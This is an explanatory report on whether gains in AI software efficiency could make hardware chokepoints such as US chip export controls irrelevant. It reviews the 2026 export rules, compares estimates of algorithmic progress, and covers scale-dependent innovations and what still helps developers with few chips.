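# Could software efficiency gains make hardware chokepoints irrelevant to AI control?

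## What hardware controls are and how efficient software could get around them

Hardware controls on artificial intelligence are rules that let a government see, license or stop the use of the specialised chips that run AI models. This practice is called compute governance, with "compute" meaning the computation a model uses and, by extension, the chips that supply it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have proposed going much further, with chip registries, monitoring inside data centres and joint control over the largest training runs. These measures rest on the assumption that a dangerous AI system needs a lot of scarce hardware. Better software weakens that assumption by letting developers reach the same level of ability with less computation.

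### What a model needs computation for

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer repeatedly feeds the network text or other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. Engineers measure both kinds of work in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and rate chips in FLOP per second.

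By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 500 years to do this, while 20,000 such chips would take about nine days. Producing one token with the finished model takes only about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

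Building a model takes computing on an industrial scale, but running one copy takes far less. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of customers takes many more. Most AI computation goes to inference, which means running models rather than training them, and the same paper cites an Nvidia estimate of 80 to 90 percent.

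Developers buy all this hardware because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and parameters grow. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference with larger budgets and larger clusters of chips.

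### Why governments can control chips more easily than code

The technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and secrecy laws have a poor record of preventing this. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute requires physical chips, and Sastry and colleagues base the case for governing them on four properties.

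Large collections of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building with permits and a grid connection. One estimate found only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. But a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images of a building don't show which model is running there. Detection would also become harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many small sites.

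Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can cut its power or network connection, and computing time that one customer uses is unavailable to others. They can be counted, and their ratings for speed, memory and communication are published. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. Each of these stages is a hardware chokepoint, meaning a point in the supply or use of AI chips where so few actors operate that a government can monitor or restrict it.

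Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways a government can use this hold. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using large-scale AI, for example by making cloud companies report their biggest customers. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a data-centre operator can learn something from traffic patterns without reading a customer's data, because a cluster that serves users exchanges data with the internet constantly, while a cluster in training mostly reads files stored on site. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others, by subsidy or denial. Enforcement means using the hardware to make developers follow rules, for instance with chips that cannot be linked in large numbers, or with a cryptographic "start switch" for risky training runs that several parties must activate together.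 Much of this enforcement is still speculative. Export control, which is allocation by denial, is the part that governments have tried at scale.

### The controls in force in December 2026

The US relaxed some chip export controls in 2026 and reinforced others. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), loosened the rules for mid-range chips. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. Chinese companies also cannot avoid the licensing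 rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for firms whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Such companies could still rent chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed, which filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology firms without any of the chips entering China.

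BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve companies from the embargoed countries have 90 days to obtain a licence.

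Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The January rule caps chips reviewed case by case at just under 21,000 units each, so about 570 of the strongest of them would reach the threshold. That many could train the 70-billion-parameter model described above in less than a year, and the same chips can do more each time software improves.

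The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced. This removed the export classification for model weights. American export controls now focus on hardware more than their designers planned two years ago.

### How software could defeat them

Efficient software could get around these controls by three routes, and a measure that blocks one may do nothing about another.

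Better methods could greatly reduce the number of chips needed for training. If they cut the example model's requirement a hundredfold, 200 chips could train it in the same nine days that 20,000 once took, and 200 chips fit in an ordinary server room. Heim and colleagues concede that as a given ability takes less power and money to develop, it becomes harder to detect its development and exclude its developers.

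More efficient software could let a finished model run on a few gaming chips, which US export rules have deliberately left unrestricted. A government could still find the large company that made the model, because training it would still take a large, visible cluster, but it could not find the users. Running models with less compute would also help a state with a limited stock of chips, because it could run more copies on the same chips.

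Weights and methods could also spread, so that followers skip the compute-intensive work. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thieves can steal the weights that other developers keep private. A competitor can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or read a paper and avoid the failed experiments that preceded it. The total compute needed to make the discovery may not have fallen, but someone else has already done that work on controlled chips, and hardware controls can't stop people from copying a file.

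The routes can also combine. A leading company could train a model on a hundred thousand licensed chips and release it, and within a year enthusiasts could compress it to run on a desktop computer, without anyone using an illegal chip.

Hardware controls can also fail for reasons unrelated to efficient software, and confusing the two leads to the wrong remedy. Better chips make computation cheaper, and their gains multiply with those of software, so a fall in the price of a given ability can't be attributed to software alone. Smuggling gets restricted chips past the controls. In *No Red Flags*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, about sixty times the power draw of the 20,000-chip cluster mentioned earlier. Their public evidence is circumstantial. China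 records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China, but China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

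China's domestic chip production is a third leak of this kind. *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, projects that under strict enforcement the US would have five to seventeen times as much computing power as China in 2030, depending mainly on how fast China expands its chipmaking. Customs officers can pursue smugglers and export rules can cover chipmaking machines, but neither measure restricts the use of better training algorithms.

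### What the controls are for, and when they would be irrelevant

Whether efficient software matters depends on what a government wants from its controls. One aim is to slow a rival state. The concerns behind this aim, as listed in the November rule, are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Heim and colleagues defend compute governance on the grounds that much depends on relative position in a contest between states. The leader can also use an efficiency gain, and can apply it to more chips, so the most capable models will come from the few actors with the most compute as long as scale keeps improving models. The argument assumes that gains reach both sides and that being ahead is what counts.

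It is much less reassuring where the aim is to prevent misuse by small groups. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous after better models appear elsewhere, except to the extent that those models help with defence. The risk therefore depends on the absolute level of ability that uncontrolled hardware can support. Some dangerous abilities may never have needed much hardware. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, which Heim and colleagues put at about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. Controls aimed at giant clusters would have missed it even without further software progress.

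The remaining aim is to prevent the creation of AI that escapes human control. The leading developers are part of this danger, so the controls have to bind them as well as their rivals, and a single exception could defeat the purpose. This aim relies on the first. According to Rhodium Group, the AI company Anthropic and others who want speed limits on frontier development argue that the United States can slow down only if China slows down in parallel, which requires the tightest possible chip controls. Opponents, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, reply that tighter controls would hasten Chinese self-reliance and give up the leverage that comes from selling chips.

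Hardware controls are irrelevant to a capability, in a sense that evidence can test, if removing them would change neither who obtains it nor when. A leaky control can still be relevant, because a delay counts. Suppose that a control leaves an actor with 1/*r* of the compute it would otherwise have, and that software improvements divide the compute needed for the capability by *k* every year. Software then takes log *r* / log *k* years to make up for the restriction. Faster software progress shortens this delay but doesn't eliminate it. A tenfold restriction causes a delay of about 2.1 years if software improves threefold a year, and one year if it improves tenfold a year.

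The formula assumes that the restricted actor gets new methods as quickly as everyone else, that its stock of chips stays constant, and that compute is what limits it. It also stops applying once the capability requires less compute than the actor can get outside the controls. The control then no longer delays that actor's access to the capability, though it may still delay its access to more demanding capabilities, or a poorer actor's access to this one.

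## How fast the compute needed to train a given model is falling

How long a chip restriction delays anyone depends on how fast software improvements reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, and it comes from better methods and data rather than better chips. For language models, published estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. Software would take about five years to make up for a tenfold cut in someone's compute at the low end of that range, and less than seven months at the high end.

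Researchers have to infer algorithmic progress because they can't observe it directly. They record how much compute developers used and how well the resulting models performed, estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute explains, and credit the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. Any error in the other quantities therefore affects the estimate of software progress. For instance, if a database overstates the compute used to train an old model, the software behind later models looks better than it is.

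The simplest method is to fix a target and track the least compute needed to reach it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, as the target. They found that the necessary compute had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. A halving time of *T* months means that compute requirements fall by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) a year, which here is 1.68. However, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the pace could vary about tenfold between easy and hard targets. Early models need only a little more compute than later ones to reach an easy target, so better software seems to have saved little.

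### The historical baseline, 2012 to 2023

For language models, most later work starts from the estimate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They began with a scaling law from 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token in unseen text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly these two errors shrink as the model and its data grow.

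Nothing in this equation depends on the date, so a model of a given size with a given amount of data would do equally well in 2012 and in 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let both error terms shrink over time:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α) · e^(−γ*t*) + (*B*/*D*^β) · e^(−δ*t*)

Here, *t* is the number of years since a reference date. The rate γ measures how quickly better software reduces the error from limited model size, and δ does the same for limited data.

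To get a halving time, one treats better software as if it enlarged the model. Multiplying the size term by e^(−γ*t*) has the same effect as multiplying *N* by e^(γ*t*/α), because the equation raises *N* to the power α. This "effective" number of parameters has doubled once γ*t*/α equals ln 2, about 0.69, which takes *T*ₙ = (α/γ) · ln 2 years. By the same reasoning, the effective amount of data doubles every *T*ᴅ = (β/δ) · ln 2 years. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time *T* of effective compute follows from

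1/*T* = 1/*T*ₙ + 1/*T*ᴅ

Suppose, in round numbers, that better software doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months. Effective compute would then double every 8 months, so the compute a developer needs to reach a given loss would halve every 8 months.

To estimate the constants, the team gathered results from around 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. For 231 of more than 400 models, they had the loss, date, parameter count and training data size that the equation needs. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, leaving out one data point at a time and checking how well each version, fitted to the rest, predicted it.

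Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version they published at NeurIPS keeps the estimate of about 8 months but gives a wider 90 percent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months, which means the compute needed falls between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The central estimate, about 2.8-fold a year, is the source of the "3× a year" that many papers quote. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which models how fast AI could improve itself, still uses the 8.4 months as one of four inputs for its rate of efficiency gains.

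Extrapolating the trend over the nine years from 2014 implies that better software was worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues advise caution about that number because they saw no gain of that size in their data and found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one. One reason is that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

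The team estimates that extra compute and data brought 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in predicting text, and better algorithms 5 to 40 percent. Without the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design on which today's language models are based, developers would have needed about seven times the compute to get the same improvement, with an interval of 3 to 46 times. That gain equals nearly two years of average progress in algorithms.

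The equation also treats every laboratory as having equally good software at any given date, although some clearly have better methods and data. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result substantially in either direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, called this argument potentially devastating and accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

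### Estimates from benchmark scores

Skill at predicting Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or help plan an experiment, so later estimates use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 of them in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, much as chess ratings do for players and puzzles. A model's expected score is 50 percent when the two numbers are equal, and it follows an S-shaped curve towards 100 as capability exceeds difficulty or towards 0 as capability falls short. The team estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI now updates the results continuously as the Epoch Capabilities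 Index (ECI).

To separate software from compute, they used a simple relation:

*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*

The equation *C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b* relates a model's capability, *C*, to its training compute in FLOP, *F*. The slope *k* is how much capability rises with ln(*F*), and *b* is the part that compute does not explain, which is attributed to the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and data and differ mainly in training compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Software progress therefore raised capability each year by as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, would have.

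That answer depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. Llama 2 gives a slope of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower slope means that compute adds less capability, so software must have contributed more to the observed progress. Across the three generations, the plausible rates range from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

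Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in a 2025 essay that the compute needed to train a given model was falling by "maybe ~4x/year" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). He started from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year and thought progress had probably sped up a good deal since. He wrote that leading companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. His guess carries some weight because he can see Anthropic's unpublished results, but he showed no calculation.

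The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Aaron Scher measured it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. He combined Epoch AI's training compute figures with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score threshold, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, fitted a line through them and used its slope as the rate of progress.

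The average slope, weighted by Scher's judgement, is a fall in compute requirements of about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. Individual slopes range from 2-fold a year at one threshold to almost 30,000-fold at another, and none is based on more than eight models. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

He also checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year.

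Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho estimated a gain of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, but called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2-fold to 6-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. It points out that a legal threshold set in training compute must fall as fast as efficiency rises, or it will miss the models it was meant to cover.

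The slowest recent estimate comes from the best-documented training runs, those of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model size, data and target stay the same, and contestants document every record. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach analysed the contest and estimated that efficiency for models of this kind improved 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2-fold including the effect of better data and better use of it. The contest cannot show gains that appear only in large models, and some of the winning tricks probably work only at its small scale.

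The table converts each central estimate into a halving time. The last column applies that halving time to a developer whose compute a government has cut tenfold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Halving time | Time to make up for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 18 months | 59 months |
| Gundlach, with better data | Small models, 2019–2026 | 2.2× | 10.5 months | 35 months |
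| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 27 months |
| Amodei | Informed guess, 2025 | 4× | 6 months | 20 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI survey | Best guess for all training | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3 months | 10 months |
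| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 60× | 2 months | 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts as performance. The 8-month figure covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. This can greatly raise benchmark scores without making the model better at predicting Wikipedia text, so estimates based on loss, a measure of prediction error, leave these gains out. Ho's survey lists a gain of roughly 10-fold from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, and gains of 5-fold to 30-fold from individual post-training techniques.

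Benchmark-based estimates include these gains but usually count only the compute used in pretraining. Scher thinks post-training added less than a tenth to that figure for most of the models he used, although some, such as xAI's Grok 4, took far more. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use. The newer Qwen model wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run than the larger model it beat. It still saved compute in training, since the two models scored about the same before post-training. The higher running cost may hardly matter to someone who needs only a few answers.

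Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data. Both problems affect newer models more than older ones, so they make progress look faster than it was. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates, but only a little, because the improvements partly carry over to other tasks.

The difference between advancing the frontier and catching up to it is larger. Frontier estimates measure how much software advances improve the best models for a given amount of compute. Followers can use the leader's methods and train on its model's outputs, and they know from the start that the capability is achievable. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT model and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT.

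Researchers disagree about whether to include such savings in the total. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled because they wanted to relate capability to the compute used in the final training run. Scher included them, arguing that existing models will be available to help train future ones. For assessing hardware controls, Scher's choice is better when developers can use a stronger model, through either an open-weight release or a paid service. It would overstate the abilities of a developer without that access.

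*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold over its sample period. Software improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold in that time, and growth in compute drove most of the advance at the frontier. The 8,000-fold figure also includes techniques specific to individual developers and quirks of individual models. Developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same result.

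That spread can distort catch-up estimates. If the first model to reach a threshold used compute inefficiently, the next one will seem to show a large improvement in software. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the higher thresholds, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute, though software had not improved tenfold in that week. Ho gives a similar case in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the annual improvement would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

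One critic argued that the 60-fold figure came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. He proposed separate estimates for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. For three thresholds that had never involved either model, compute requirements had still fallen 17-fold to 26-fold a year.

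The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but noted that losing two data points had moved the average considerably and that he trusted the median more. He also agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up. Both then forecast how far the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would fall in the year after its release. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall and the critic about 13-fold. The critic warned that comparing benchmark scores would probably overstate true catch-up.

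Nearly all these studies also depend on data from Epoch AI. Both its own index-based estimate and Scher's use its training-compute figures, many of which are guesses because developers disclose little about their models. Early versions of Scher's analysis found that the compute needed was falling about 200-fold a year, until he traced the result to a couple of wrong entries in the database.

### Whether the headline rates describe one process

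Byrnes's more basic objection is that three well-known figures agree closely only by coincidence. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed halves every 8 months. Amodei's figure of a 4-fold improvement a year implies halving every 6 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) derives a 3-fold improvement a year, or halving every 7.5 months, from the cost of running finished models. The last figure is for inference, not training, and Byrnes thinks both training figures are misleading, for different reasons.

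Byrnes thinks Epoch AI's rate is largely an artefact of growing scale. Suppose, he says, that the transformer's advantage over older designs was ten times greater at 2025 model sizes than at 2018 sizes. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, Epoch AI's method would still have recorded a tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025.

He finds Amodei's rate too high to believe, since 4-fold a year for seven years would be 16,000-fold. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and see the share of their capacity in use drop from 60 to 40 percent because communication problems leave them idle more often. Engineers then restore it to 60 percent. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold software gain and also counts the new chips at full strength as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

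Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency less than 10-fold in total since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He treats other changes separately. Techniques for handling long texts matter, but he could not quantify their effect. Tuning code to particular hardware can save a lot, but only until the chips are fully used. Better data, including data from stronger models, matters a great deal. He does not think new kinds of training, such as training for reasoning, can be expressed as efficiency gains.

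As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. That is similar to the familiar headline rate, but it includes savings from cheaper hardware. Byrnes's rough breakdown attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to tuning and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold fall, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is close to Gundlach's 2.2-fold for models of the same class.

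The breakdown is guesswork, and Byrnes says that he wrote quickly and has never trained a language model. His treatment of post-training is the weakest part. If training a small model to reason lets it match a larger one without that training, the developer has saved compute by the ordinary definition, whatever the method is called. His argument about scale is stronger, and it matters for hardware controls because a gain that appears only as training runs grow does little for a developer whose access to chips a government has limited. Better data could help such a developer more, since files are easy to copy.

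Which rate to use therefore depends on the goal. A group that wants to reproduce an existing capability can learn from finished models, so the most defensible range is 10-fold to 20-fold a year, close to where Scher and his critic both ended up. A state trying to push past the frontier with fewer chips has no more advanced model to learn from, so the estimates of 3-fold to 6-fold a year are a better guide. Even these may be out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although larger training runs could account for part of that.

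## How much of that progress reaches developers with little compute

Developers with few chips don't share equally in software progress. Many of the best-known improvements save much compute only in large training runs, so rates of progress measured at the frontier overstate how much these improvements help a small developer. But a small developer can train on a stronger model's answers to acquire abilities that would take far more compute to build from scratch.

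### Improvements that pay off mainly in large training runs

Researchers call an innovation scale-dependent if the factor by which it reduces compute varies with the size of the training run. Suppose that an innovation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It saves six hours on the small run, which would otherwise take one data-centre chip about three days. On 20,000 chips, it shortens the large run from about two weeks to three and a half days.

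If one of these innovations appeared every year, a developer working at 10²⁵ FLOP could make up for a tenfold cut in compute in about two years. This assumes that an innovation's value rises smoothly with scale, so that each is worth a factor of about 3.1 at the 10²⁴ FLOP the developer has left. If each were still worth a factor of 4 after the cut, recovery would take about 20 months. At 10²⁰ FLOP, recovery would take at least 24 years.

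Such an innovation also produces the distortion that Byrnes described. If a company adopts it at 10²⁰ FLOP and then only buys more chips until it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the historical record will show a further 3.6-fold gain in software efficiency.

Gundlach and his co-authors argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the recorded progress is of this kind. They looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Epoch AI's historical trend implies. First they ran ablations: they swapped one modern component of a small transformer for its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), the encoding of word order and several other components. Most of the swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

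The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a 21.7-fold advantage over a pre-transformer model, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold advantage. Including published estimates for improvements that the team didn't test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team then trained models of several sizes to see whether the advantage grows. Their older design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. For both designs, loss fell with training compute *C* as

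*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α)

where 1.9 is the error that no model can remove and *A* is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To reach a given loss, the LSTM therefore needs more compute than the transformer by a factor that grows as *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or *C*^0.28, with *C* now the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in *C* nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments it was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took the LSTM about a hundred times more compute. A transformer with its main post-2017 refinements removed had an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements were worth about as much in small runs as in larger ones.

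The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, so that ten times the compute meant 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, showed that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. Following the old advice wasted only a small share of the compute in runs of the size Kaplan had studied, but that share grows as runs get larger.

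When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for about 2.6-fold, which multiply to roughly 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and on that scale the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only 20-fold, which is smaller than the gain from a decade of hardware progress.

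The 88 percent share is more certain than the 3,360-fold total. The team's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they had to extrapolate to 2023 compute budgets, which were more than ten thousand times those of their largest runs. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930-fold. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. In every variant the team tried, however, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress.

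*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, converts the first version's figures into rates. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept enlarging their training runs. For developers who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from a single change, the switch to the transformer.

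Even this may understate how much of the progress depends on scale. Gundlach's team assigned a constant twofold gain to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. Forethought cites two later estimates, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

### What still works in small runs

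Some improvements help small developers. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which have little effect in small training runs or even make results worse. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each change, they counted the training steps the modified model needed to match the loss an unmodified model reached after 50,000 steps. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared the steps each model took to reach the modified model's best loss.

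| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal values in a steady range) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when running a model) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with fewer others) | 0.52× | 0.96× |

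A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient. FlashAttention reorganises a calculation to suit the chip's memory and saves almost no FLOP, but it shortened training by 22 percent for the smaller model and 34 percent for the larger one. A developer short of chips benefits as much from finishing training a third sooner as from needing a third fewer operations.

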